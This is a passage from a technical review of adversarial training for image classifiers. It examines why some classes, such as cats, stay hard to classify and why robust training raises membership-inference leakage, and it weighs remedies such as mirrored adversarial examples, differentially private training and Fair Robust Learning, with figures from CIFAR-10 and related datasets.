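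Hu and colleagues also found flaws in Ma and colleagues' proof that adversarial training produces a larger variance than standard training when the spreads are equal. One step is missing, and one inequality fails when ε is small. The conclusion still follows from the original paper's formulas for the two errors, because the term that separates them grows with the training ε.

Gaps between groups of people may respond differently to ε. *Fast & Fair* (2024) reports that robust training may worsen standard fairness measures when ε is very small but can improve them when it is larger. In one test, an ε of 0.18 improved every fairness measure on the training data and cut test accuracy from about 78% to 73%. At 0.2, with longer training, the classifier did not predict the positive outcome for anyone. Such a classifier treats every group alike but is useless, so better fairness scores at a large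 ε may partly result from the classifier no longer distinguishing between people.

### Classes that resemble each other

Another possible cause is that hard classes share features with similar classes, as cats do with dogs. Benz and colleagues suggested this after finding that different networks have low accuracy on the same classes, which suggests the cause is in the data rather than the network. When a standard CIFAR-10 network confused two classes, it tended to mistake each for the other about equally often.

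CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five similar classes, such as people or reptiles. Benz and colleagues found that most of the network's mistakes were between classes in the same group. It often confused the classes of people with one another but almost never mistook a person for a reptile.

They also tested whether the class differences come from non-robust features, which an attacker can easily change. They trained one network on a dataset with mainly robust features and another on a dataset with mainly non-robust features. Accuracy differed between classes in both networks, so non-robust features alone do not explain why some classes are hard.

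In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of similar classes more directly. They adversarially trained one network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat images were the same in both, so their spread alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

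In another test, the researchers paired birds with deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. For both standard and robust networks, accuracy on birds rose and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank as the other class got further away. The extra gap from adversarial training also shrank.

Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy was higher for classes that were further from the others on average, but it was not clearly related to a class's variance. Lee and colleagues conclude that distance matters more than variance, contrary to Xu and colleagues' account. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with cats because it has only ten data points and the distances come from the trained robust networks themselves. A network that confuses two classes probably also represents them as close together, so a short distance could be a result of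 poor accuracy as well as a cause.

In the same paper's theory, the accuracy gap depends on spread as well as distance. Lee and colleagues use almost the same two-class model as Xu and colleagues and prove that the gap grows as the centres move closer. Their formulas subtract ε from half the distance between the centres, so a larger ε has the same effect on robust error as a shorter distance. But if the two classes had equal spreads, there would be no gap at any distance, because each class is equally far from the other.

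With three or more classes, the distance between classes can produce an accuracy gap on its own. Suppose three equally common classes have centres at −3, 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundaries are at −1.5 and 1.5. The error is 6.7% on each outer class and 13.4% on the middle one, because it has neighbours on both sides. An attacker with ε = 0.5 raises these errors to 15.9% and 31.7%.

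In this example, adversarial training does not move either boundary, so the standard errors stay the same. But if it also makes the classifier ignore weak features, as in Xu and colleagues' extended model, and this leaves the centres only 2 apart, the standard errors rise to 15.9% and 31.7%. Both errors and the gap between them grow by a factor of 2.4. This is closer to the CIFAR-10 results than the two-class example is, in which the hard class's error grew by a much larger factor.

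Similarity between classes also predicts which mistakes a network makes. Lee and colleagues found that a robust network under attack mostly mistook cats for similar classes, such as dogs, rather than for the classes it recognised best. When a class is hard because it is rare, the network tends to mistake it for common classes instead, which suggests that its low accuracy has a different cause.

### The confusion matrix

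A confusion matrix records how often a classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to derive a bound on the worst-class robust error. In this matrix, the columns are true classes, the rows are predicted classes, and the entries for correct predictions are set to zero. Each column then sums to the error on that class, and the largest sum is the worst-class error.

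Their bound has the form:

worst-class robust error on new data ≤ ν · ‖C‖ + a term for generalisation

C is the robust confusion matrix on the training data, which also counts narrowly correct predictions as mistakes. ‖C‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The value of ν depends on the number of classes and is at most the square root of that number, or about 3.2 for ten classes. The generalisation term grows with ε and the size of the network's weights, and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training examples.

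Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices and found that ν never had to exceed 1.16, so they consider the bound tight. But random matrices tend to spread mistakes across all the classes. If a classifier made mistakes on only one class and divided them equally among the other nine, ν would have to be 3. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the most unequal classifiers, which matter most here.

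The generalisation term is a bigger problem. It multiplies together the sizes of the weights in every layer, so for a deep network it can easily exceed 100%, and the bound then rules nothing out. Even a tight bound would only limit how bad the worst class could be, given the pattern of mistakes in training, and would not explain why one class is harder than another.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) extends this idea to randomized smoothing. It equates the spectral norm with the largest eigenvalue, which is correct if classes are confused equally often in both directions but not in general. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) uses a similar bound for datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others.

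Jin and colleagues also found that the class with the lowest robust accuracy can differ between training and test data. They saw this when they attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. The models of Xu, Hu and Ma and their colleagues cannot reproduce this, because they assume unlimited training data, which makes training and test accuracy the same.

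## Do the two harms share a cause?

An attacker can most easily identify training images from the classes that a robust model classifies worst. Memorisation links the two harms, because when a model fits its whole training set, its mistakes on new images help an attacker tell those images from the training images. In theory, accuracy gaps between classes can also arise without memorisation, so the harms probably have partly separate causes.

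### Leakage by class

Song and colleagues tested their attacks on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model one class at a time. For each class, the attacker set a confidence cut-off using 500 training images and 500 test images, then applied it to the rest. The table compares the accuracy of these attacks with each class's robust error in the adversarially trained model from Xu and colleagues' 2020 paper. The last column gives the attack accuracy to expect from that error alone. All figures are percentages.

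| Class | Robust error | Attack, original image | Attack, perturbed image | Expected from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 82.7 | 90.43 | 87.64 | 89.4 |
| Deer | 74.7 | 82.30 | 81.83 | 85.4 |
| Bird | 68.4 | 80.16 | 79.71 | 82.2 |
| Dog | 66.4 | 81.34 | 81.57 | 81.2 |
| Frog | 51.5 | 75.34 | 77.66 | 73.8 |
| Horse | 47.0 | 69.54 | 72.92 | 71.5 |
| Plane | 44.9 | 70.88 | 72.21 | 70.5 |
| Truck | 42.3 | 68.13 | 71.86 | 69.2 |
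| Ship | 40.8 | 69.16 | 74.36 | 68.4 |
| Car | 34.3 | 63.57 | 67.52 | 65.2 |

With original images, the inference advantage was about 81% on cats and 27% on cars. Ranking the classes by leakage gives almost the same order as ranking them by robust error, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

The expected figures assume a simple attack, which perturbs an image and guesses "member" if the model still classifies it correctly. Song and colleagues' model correctly classified 96.08% of its training images after perturbation. If that share were the same in every class, the attack would flag 96.08% of the cats in the training set and 17.3% of new cats, so it would be right 89.4% of the time. For each of the ten classes, the expected accuracy is within 6 percentage points of what the perturbed-image attack achieved. Uneven robust accuracy alone would therefore produce differences in leakage about as large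 as those observed.

This comparison combines two different networks, because Song and colleagues don't report accuracy by class. They also don't give a class-by-class breakdown for the standard model, so it is unclear how much of the unevenness adversarial training caused. Some of it was probably there already, because standard models also do worse on unseen images of cats than on unseen images of cars. That alone would make cat images easier to attack if the model fitted both classes' training images perfectly. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues also point out in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that Shokri and colleagues' original attack succeeded more often on some classes than on others.

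### Unequal privacy risk

Most studies of membership inference measure leakage over a whole population, as Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2022) noted in *Understanding Disparate Effects of Membership Inference Attacks and their Countermeasures*. Kulynych and colleagues developed a theory for subgroups, which can be classes or groups of people. They define a subgroup's vulnerability as the attacker's inference advantage on examples from that subgroup.

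Suppose the attacker knows which subgroup an example belongs to and makes the best possible use of the model's output. Kulynych and colleagues prove that the vulnerability of subgroup z is then:

the maximum over T of | P(output in T | member, z) − P(output in T | non-member, z) |

Here T is any set of possible outputs. The formula measures how much the model's behaviour differs between the subgroup's training examples and new examples from the same subgroup. If the attacker sees only whether each prediction is right, the formula reduces to the subgroup's generalisation gap.

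A model can leak even if it does not overfit on average. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose average loss is the same on training and new data, but on the new data a few people account for most of the loss. An attacker can use this difference.

They also warn that simply applying existing attacks to small subgroups can exaggerate the differences between them. Sampling error can't explain the gap between cats and cars, since each class had 4,500 training images and 500 test images left for the attack, but it could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the one between horses and ships.

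The formula applies no matter why a model is less accurate on new examples from a class. If the model still classifies nearly all its training examples from that class correctly, lower accuracy on new ones means more leakage. The match between leakage and error in CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training causes both harms through the same mechanism.

Rare training examples may be one cause of both harms. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found higher leakage for minority subgroups on every dataset it tested. All CIFAR-10 classes are the same size, but a class can still contain rare kinds of image, which a model may be able to learn only by memorising them.

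### Memorising hard images

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a robust network can memorise by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Random labels left no pattern to learn, so the network could fit them only by memorising each one. With TRADES, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without perturbation. PGD training failed on the same task because its gradients were unstable, but adding the ordinary loss on unmodified images early in training fixed this.

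With the correct labels, the network first fits the easier images and later memorises the hard ones. Dong and colleagues argue that this memorisation causes robust overfitting. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical order, so which images are hard depends mostly on the dataset. Similarly, Benz and colleagues found that different networks do badly on the same classes.

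In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what a network gains from fitting these images, using the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that a network most often got wrong during training. A network adversarially trained on the full dataset reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them scored 0%. A network did fairly well on the 5,000 easiest images even without training on them.

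That is close to a perfect membership leak, because an attacker could perturb one of the hard images and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the images, since any network would probably do badly on them without training on them. But the jump to 100% shows that the network memorised them.

This memorisation does not make the model more robust on new images. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, robust accuracy on the test set fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing those images instead raised it to 48.81%. In another test, removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%, so the hard images help with unmodified inputs.

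*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), connects memorisation to accuracy more directly. The researchers used memorisation scores from standard training to label about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images atypical. They then adversarially trained networks on all the typical images plus none, some or all of the atypical ones.

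Fitting the atypical images raised standard accuracy on similar test images to about 40%, but robust accuracy on those test images stayed near 10% throughout training. It also lowered accuracy on typical test images. An 18-layer network trained without any atypical images had a standard accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% on typical test images. Including all the atypical images reduced these to 85% and 44%, even though the network had far more training data. Under standard training, including them caused no such drop.

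Xu and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from images that look like another class. One plate in CIFAR-100 looks a lot like an apple, and a network that learns to call such images plates will make more mistakes on apples. Memorisation could plausibly cause both harms this way, since memorising the plate exposes it as a training image and lowers accuracy on a similar class. But the experiment compares typical with atypical images, so it does not show that memorisation widens the gap between classes. The gap would widen only if the damage fell mainly on the hard classes.

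A larger ε makes overfitting worse. Dong and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when ε was small, and *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that the extra generalisation gap from training on hard examples grows with ε.

The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) concludes that adversarial training increases leakage because most adversarial examples are hard enough that the model memorises them. But Li and colleagues found that the *added* privacy risk falls mainly on typical images, so the images whose memorisation reduces accuracy may not be the ones that account for most of the added leakage.

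### A framework for side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey how defences against one risk affect other risks. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation cause these side effects. They measure overfitting over a whole dataset and memorisation for each example, and show on simulated data that a model can have one without the other.

The table summarises what they record for adversarial training.

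| Risk | Effect of adversarial training | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Lower | The loss is smoother and the boundary is further from the data |
| Poisoning, or tampering with training data | Higher | Attackers can target the stable features the model relies on |
| Copying the model through queries | Higher | Similar outputs around each input may reduce the queries needed |
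| Membership inference | Higher | Outputs differ more between members and non-members |
| Reconstructing training data | Higher | The model's gradients are easier to interpret |
| Inferring a person's hidden attribute, such as race | Unexplored | – |
| Inferring a property of the dataset, such as its share of women | Higher | The model learns stable features that reflect the property |
| Discriminatory behaviour | Higher | Rare classes gain less robustness |

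The entries for membership inference and discriminatory behaviour are based on separate sets of papers, so they are not evidence that both harms grew in the same model. The entry for reconstruction now looks too simple because the 2026 face experiments gave conflicting results.

Duddu and colleagues also give a rule for predicting side effects from factors that a defence and a risk share. In the next table, a plus sign means that the defence works better, or the risk is greater, as the factor increases, and a minus sign means the reverse.

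| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Discriminatory behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | + | − | |
| Number of rare classes | − | + | + |
| Reliance on stable features | + | − | |
| Smoothness of the loss | + | | |
| Difference in outputs between members and non-members | + | + | |
| Difference in outputs between groups | | | + |
| Distance of training examples from the boundary | + | − | |
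| Model capacity | + | + | |

Under the rule, a defence increases a risk if both have the same sign for a factor, and reduces it if the signs are opposite. For membership inference, two of the six shared factors point to more leakage and four to less. When factors disagree, Duddu and colleagues use expert judgement to decide which one dominates. They usually favour the smoothness of the loss, the differences in outputs and the distance from the boundary, but here the last two point in opposite directions. They therefore reach the correct answer, more leakage, only if they choose the right factor.

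The only factor that adversarial training and discriminatory behaviour share is the number of rare classes. Its signs for the two are opposite, so the rule wrongly predicts that adversarial training reduces discrimination. Duddu and colleagues list this as an exception, because people in a minority group need not belong to a rare class. They also say that their framework identifies correlations rather than causes. The framework is a useful list of side effects to test for, but it provides little support for the idea that memorisation causes both harms.

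### One cause or two?

In theory, each harm can occur without the other. In Xu and colleagues' boundary-shift model, adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between classes, but the training data are unlimited, so an attacker has nothing to learn. In Hayes's model, the two classes are mirror images, so their error rates are equal, but adversarial training can still increase leakage.

The two harms also seem to depend on different factors. According to Duddu and colleagues, more training data reduces membership leakage and a larger network increases it, but neither affects the disparity between classes. The evidence for the claim about disparity is weaker than it sounds, because they cite Benz and colleagues, whose similarity measure shows whether the same classes stay weak but not how large the gap is. In Xu and colleagues' 2020 results, the class gap after adversarial training was smaller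 in the wider network, which suggests that network size does matter. Greater width may therefore increase leakage while reducing the class gap, although the class-gap comparison covers only two networks.

Duddu and colleagues report that training a model to treat groups more equally makes membership inference easier, because the model memorises some records from minority groups. If memorisation caused both harms, such training might be expected to reduce leakage instead. Chang and Shokri report in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that it does not remove the differences in vulnerability between groups. The 2026 audit of fairness methods found that some methods reduced a subgroup's risk, while others shifted it unevenly. None of this work is specific to adversarial training.

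Most likely, hard classes lose accuracy for several reasons, including their similarity to other classes, and memorisation turns that loss into privacy leakage. For example, if a network fits nearly all its perturbed training images but misclassifies most new images of cats, its outputs will reveal which cat images it was trained on, regardless of why cats are hard to classify. Memorising atypical images may then lower accuracy further.

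Measuring leakage and accuracy for each class throughout training would help separate these effects. If memorisation drives the class gap, the gap should widen once robust overfitting begins. Tian and colleagues tracked each class's robust accuracy during training and found that the gap on ImageNet grew, but they attributed this to a three-stage training method and did not measure leakage.

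## Can the privacy cost be reduced?

Developers can remove much of the extra leakage, because a lot of it comes from robustness on the training images that does not carry over to new ones. On Fashion-MNIST, some robust models leak less than a standard model. Leakage is harder to reduce on CIFAR-10, where the best results come from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) or from applying differential privacy to a network pretrained on public images.

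### Regularisation

A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that discourages overfitting. Song and colleagues tested one that another group had designed to make robustness carry over to new images. It compares the network's logits (its raw scores for each class) on unmodified and perturbed images, and increases the loss the more they differ in their averages and in how they vary together.

The table shows its effect on PGD training. All figures are percentages.

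| Dataset | Regulariser | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | No | 96.69 | 99.00 | 77.63 | 68.83 |
| Yale Face | Yes | 94.75 | 99.26 | 88.52 | 63.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 90.88 | 96.91 | 68.06 | 64.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 86.98 | 81.59 | 78.65 | 51.49 |

On Yale Face, the regulariser halved the robust generalisation gap, from 21.4 to 10.7 points, and lowered standard accuracy by about 2 points. The inference advantage fell from 37.7% to 26.3%, which is still more than twice the standard model's 11.7%.

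On Fashion-MNIST, the attack on the regularised model was barely better than guessing, and less accurate than on the standard model, where it was right 57.12% of the time. Robust accuracy on test images rose by more than 10 points, but standard accuracy fell to 5.2 points below the standard model's. The regularised model classified only 88.97% of its unmodified training images correctly, so it leaked less partly because it had fitted its training data less closely.

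Nasr and colleagues designed a regulariser that runs a membership attack at every training step and penalises the model for the attack's success. Song and colleagues say it also works for robust models, but they did not test this.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a trained model's logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T above 1, the probabilities move closer together but keep their order, so the model's predictions and accuracy do not change. Song and colleagues found that raising T made their attacks less accurate on the PGD-trained Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST models.

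Temperature scaling hides the leak without removing it. An attacker who knows the temperature T can recover the original probabilities by raising each scaled probability to the power T and rescaling the results to add up to one, unless the model rounds its outputs.

An attacker can also ignore the probabilities and check only whether the model still classifies a perturbed image correctly. The robust accuracies in the table imply that this attack would be right 64.4% of the time on the unregularised Fashion-MNIST model, almost the same as the 64.49% of the best confidence cut-off. On Yale Face it would be right 60.7% of the time, compared with 68.83%. Changing the temperature would not affect this attack, but the attacker needs a way to compute the perturbations, such as a copy of the model or a similar model of their own.

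Predicted classes reveal a lot about standard models as well. Hayes cites 2020 work by Choo and colleagues, in which attacks that used the loss were only 10% better than one that checked whether the predicted class was correct.

### Early stopping and fewer adversarial examples

Stopping adversarial training early should reduce leakage with little downside, since it also prevents robust overfitting. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) tracked a membership attack over 200 passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack on their adversarially trained network kept improving, but it became more successful than the same attack on an undefended network only after about 100 passes. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack was never more successful against the adversarially trained network.

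Those results probably overstate how well early stopping protects privacy. Thakkar and colleagues used unmodified images for the attack in this test, and perturbed images usually reveal more about a robust model's training data. Their network was also small, with a standard accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10, and a larger one could memorise its training images sooner.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which favours flat parts of the loss surface, brought leakage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 close to the level of standard training. Flatness may be only part of the reason, because perturbing the weights also makes the training images harder to fit.

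Developers can also train on fewer adversarial examples. Yan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Membership Inference Resistance*, noticed that each image's adversarial examples cluster in a small area, and suspected that networks overfit there. They replaced half of the adversarial examples with mirrored ones, which apply the opposite change to the image. If an attack brightens a pixel by 5, the mirrored example darkens it by 5. A mirrored example stays within ε and takes almost no time to compute.

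For comparison, they also replaced half of the adversarial examples with unmodified images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last column shows the result of the better attack, whether it used original or perturbed images.

| Training method | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 0 | 0 | 57.7 |
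| PGD | 87.0 | 98.4 | 47.3 | 78.9 |
| PGD, half unmodified | 89.0 | 89.9 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| PGD, half mirrored | 86.9 | 73.7 | 47.1 | 64.9 |
| TRADES | 89.2 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 65.4 |
| TRADES, half unmodified | 87.7 | 55.0 | 44.0 | 59.2 |
| TRADES, half mirrored | 90.5 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 60.0 |

With PGD, mirrored examples halved the attacker's inference advantage and left robust accuracy on test images almost unchanged. Robust accuracy on training images fell by 25 points, but those 25 points had mostly made the attack easier. Training time also fell, from 81 hours to 44.

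Mirroring did not help TRADES in the same way. Unmodified images gave slightly less leakage and slightly more robustness, so the benefit with TRADES seems to come from using fewer adversarial examples. All of these figures are average attack accuracies, and LiRA might find leaks that they don't show.

### More training data

More training data reduces each image's influence on the model, but in Hayes's experiments leakage fell more slowly for robust models than for standard ones. Extra data can therefore lower a robust model's leakage while increasing it relative to a standard model's.

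In an extreme example from Hayes's two-class model, with the robust weights corrected and μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, going from 4 training examples to 16 cuts the robust loss gap by about 89%. But the standard loss gap shrinks much faster, so the ratio of the robust gap to the standard gap rises from 2.3 to about 200. Real networks will not follow these numbers closely.

If the extra data describe real people, training on them may make each member of the training set harder to identify, but it also increases the number of people whose membership an attacker could infer.

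Generated images avoid this problem because they do not add anyone new, but they are not necessarily private, since the generator learned from real images and may have memorised some. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an attack on one diffusion model, a common type of generator. The attack correctly judged whether an image was in the training data 78.25% of the time, and it found 22.5% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A classifier could also memorise a training image if the generator produces near-copies of it, though more varied images may make the classifier depend less on any single original. It is unclear whether anyone has measured membership leakage from robust classifiers trained on generated images, so it is not safe to assume that such data protect privacy.

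### Combining differential privacy with adversarial training

The remedies so far reduce the success of known attacks. Differential privacy limits every possible attack. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. Training is differentially private with privacy budget b if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(model in S, trained on D) ≤ eᵇ · P(model in S, trained on D′) + τ

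where τ is a very small number, often 0.00001. For membership inference, this means that an attack's true-positive rate can be at most eᵇ times its false-positive rate, plus τ. With b = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.74% of the members.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each image in the batch.
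2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit C. This is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the network's parameters with the result.

Clipping limits how far one image can move the parameters, and the noise hides the remaining influence. The privacy guarantee weakens if an image enters the same step several times, for example as an original and several perturbed versions. If K versions are clipped separately to a limit of C, one image can change the summed gradient by up to K times C, so the same guarantee needs K times as much noise. Computing a separate gradient for each version is also slow and uses a lot of memory.

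Phan and colleagues built two early methods that avoid this problem in complicated ways. SecureSGD (2019) adds different amounts of noise to different parts of the gradient. StoBatch (2020) privately trains a second network to reconstruct the images, then uses the reconstructions for adversarial training.

*Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler solution. It averages the gradients of all versions of an image before clipping, so the image still contributes a single gradient with norm at most C. The method needs no extra noise, whether the versions are adversarial or random.

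Bu, Li and Zhao's DP-Adv (2021) replaces each image with exactly one adversarial example and then applies DP-SGD. The formal privacy guarantee should still hold, although Thakkar and colleagues worry that it doesn't because the attack that creates the examples is not private. Each adversarial example depends only on its own image and the current parameters, which the noise added in earlier steps already protects, and clipping limits its effect like that of any other image. This reasoning would fail if the attack on one image also used other images in the batch.

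Thakkar and colleagues ran membership attacks on networks trained with DP-Adv. On CIFAR-10, the attacks were right about 50% to 52% of the time in each class, whether they used unmodified or perturbed images. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Privacy budget | Private only, standard | Adversarial only, standard | Adversarial only, robust | Both, standard | Both, robust |
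|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 24.4 |

The leak is almost gone, but the model is also much less useful. A CIFAR-10 network with 43% accuracy has learned little from its training images, so it can leak little about them. The attack used a simple confidence cut-off, and a stronger one might identify more members, but at b = 3 the guarantee limits any attack to identifying about 2% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

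Starting from a network pre-trained on public images makes the combination much more accurate. Wu and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with b = 3 and used randomized smoothing to prove how large a change each prediction could withstand. Ordinary private training gave 89.7% standard accuracy, but only 3.3% of test images were provably safe from changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.25. Adding adversarial examples raised that share to 44.3% and lowered standard accuracy to 87.9%. Adding random noise instead did almost as well, at 41.8%, and took less time, so Wu and colleagues advise against adversarial training in this setting. The 0.25 limit is fairly small, since changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean size of about 1.7.

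### Does private training make models easier to fool?

Several earlier papers reported that differentially private models are easier to fool than standard ones. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, attribute this to poorly chosen settings. They trained a private classifier with b = 2 on top of a pre-trained network, without adversarial examples. When they chose the clipping limit and learning rate for standard accuracy, the classifier reached 92.87% standard accuracy and 0.16% robust accuracy at 4/255. When they chose them for robustness, it reached 89.69% standard accuracy and 68.85% robust accuracy. A non-private classifier, with settings chosen separately for its robustness, reached 53.56% robust accuracy.

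Good settings do not always make a model robust, and Bu and Zhang's result may depend on training only the final layer. When they trained all the layers of a network to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, robust accuracy at 2/255 was around 1% both with and without private training, though they had not searched carefully for robust settings.

The theory is also unsettled. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss under attack, to which the privacy noise adds a term that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. A higher upper limit allows for worse robustness but does not prove it occurs.

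### The unequal cost of differential privacy

Private training usually lowers accuracy, and Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that it does so most for under-represented groups. Later work, reviewed in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, attributes most of this effect to clipping. Images that a model gets wrong tend to have long gradients, which normally give them more influence on the next update. Suppose a typical image has a gradient of length 1 and an image from a rare group has one of length 5. Without clipping, the rare image has as much influence as five typical images whose gradients point in the same direction, but clipping with C = 1 reduces its influence to that of one typical image.

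Leaving the vulnerable group out of the training set is no solution, because other people then become the easiest to identify.

Wu and colleagues found signs that clipping also leaves some images open to attack. After private training on MNIST, the loss on one cluster of test images was still very sensitive to small pixel changes. The researchers think these are rare kinds of image that the network never learned properly. A version of clipping that gives hard images more weight reduced the problem slightly.

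Bu and Zhang's theory suggests that the two defences could harm the same classes. It uses Xu and colleagues' model of a compact class and a wide class. Without clipping, the wide class's hardest examples strongly influence the decision boundary. Clipping weakens that influence, so the boundary can settle closer to the wide class, and adversarial training moves it in the same direction. Bu and Zhang present this shift as an advantage because it can lower the average robust error, but it also raises the standard error on the wide class, which is already harder to classify.

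### Can a robust model be as private as a standard one?

The privacy cost can be reduced on Fashion-MNIST, at least against simple attacks. TRADES with mirrored examples had a robust accuracy of 73.1% and a standard accuracy of 91.0%, which was less than 2 points below that of Yan and colleagues' standard model. The best attack was right 56.7% of the time against the TRADES model and 57.2% of the time against the standard model.

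On CIFAR-10, all of Yan and colleagues' models in the table above leaked more than the standard model. PGD with AWP comes closer to the standard model's leakage when tested with LiRA, and has a robust accuracy of about 46%.

Bu and Zhang's private models have the strongest privacy guarantee. Bu and Zhang combined private training with adversarial training at an ε of 2/255, again training only the final layer on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table, calculated from the privacy budget, gives the largest share of members that any attack could find at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

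| Privacy budget | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Limit on members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 75.6% | 53.6% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 77.7% | 56.9% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 91.7% | 78.6% | 57.8% | 99.97% |
| None | 93.4% | 83.1% | 67.0% | None |

At the same false-positive rate, LiRA identified 8.2% of the members of standard CIFAR-10 models. Budgets of 2 and 4 guarantee less leakage than this. A budget of 8 guarantees almost nothing, although real attacks may identify far fewer members than its limit allows. Reducing the budget from 8 to 2 lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by only about 4 points, so the smaller budget looks worthwhile.

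The comparison favours the private models because they trained only a final layer, which has much less capacity to memorise images even without differential privacy, while the standard models in LiRA's test learned all their parameters from CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies were measured with a 20-step PGD attack, and a stronger attack could lower them.

The guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images, not the ImageNet photographs that trained the rest of the network. Developers who pre-train on sensitive data would need to protect that data separately.

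## Can the class gap be closed?

Existing methods can narrow the gap between classes, but none has closed it. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training gives the worst class a robust accuracy of about 17% under a strong attack. The best recent method raises this to 35% while keeping the average near 49%. Most of these methods lower accuracy somewhat on other classes, and their developers do not seem to have checked whether the resulting models leak more about their training data.

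### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL), the first method designed specifically to reduce the gap between classes. It tries to minimise average robust error while keeping every class's error within a set margin of the average, for example 5 percentage points.

FRL splits each class's robust error into standard error and boundary error, as TRADES does, so the developer can correct the two separately. With a single weight on robust error, increasing the weight to reduce a class's boundary error would also increase the weight on its standard error.

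1. Start from a network that has already gone through adversarial training.
2. Measure each class's standard error and boundary error on 300 images per class kept out of training.
3. If a class's error is more than 5 points above the average, raise the weight on that error for that class, in proportion to the excess.
4. Train the network with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Written as a formula, step 3 is:

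new weight = old weight + 0.05 · (class error − average error − 0.05)

This version is called reweighting. A second version, remargining, handles boundary error by training the lagging class with a larger ε, up to 16/255, instead of a larger weight. The two can be combined. The table gives percent error rates on CIFAR-10, measured with PGD at 8/255. The worst class can differ between columns.

| Training method | Standard, average | Standard, worst | Boundary, average | Boundary, worst | Robust, average | Robust, worst |
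|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5 | 33.8 | 40.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| FRL, reweighting | 16.0 | 22.5 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 57.6 | 73.3 |
| FRL, remargining | 16.9 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 75.5 |
| FRL, both | 17.0 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |

The combined version cut worst-class robust error by 13.2 points and raised average standard error by 1.5 points. It missed its target on the test images, where worst-class standard error was 9.8 points above the average and worst-class boundary error was 8.8 points above.

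On SVHN, the combined version also improved the averages. Average standard error fell from 9.4% to 7.7%, average robust error from 46.4% to 43.9%, and worst-class robust error from 73.7% to 64.0%. Some of this improvement may come from extra training, since FRL starts from an already trained network and the paper has no control trained for as long with equal weights.

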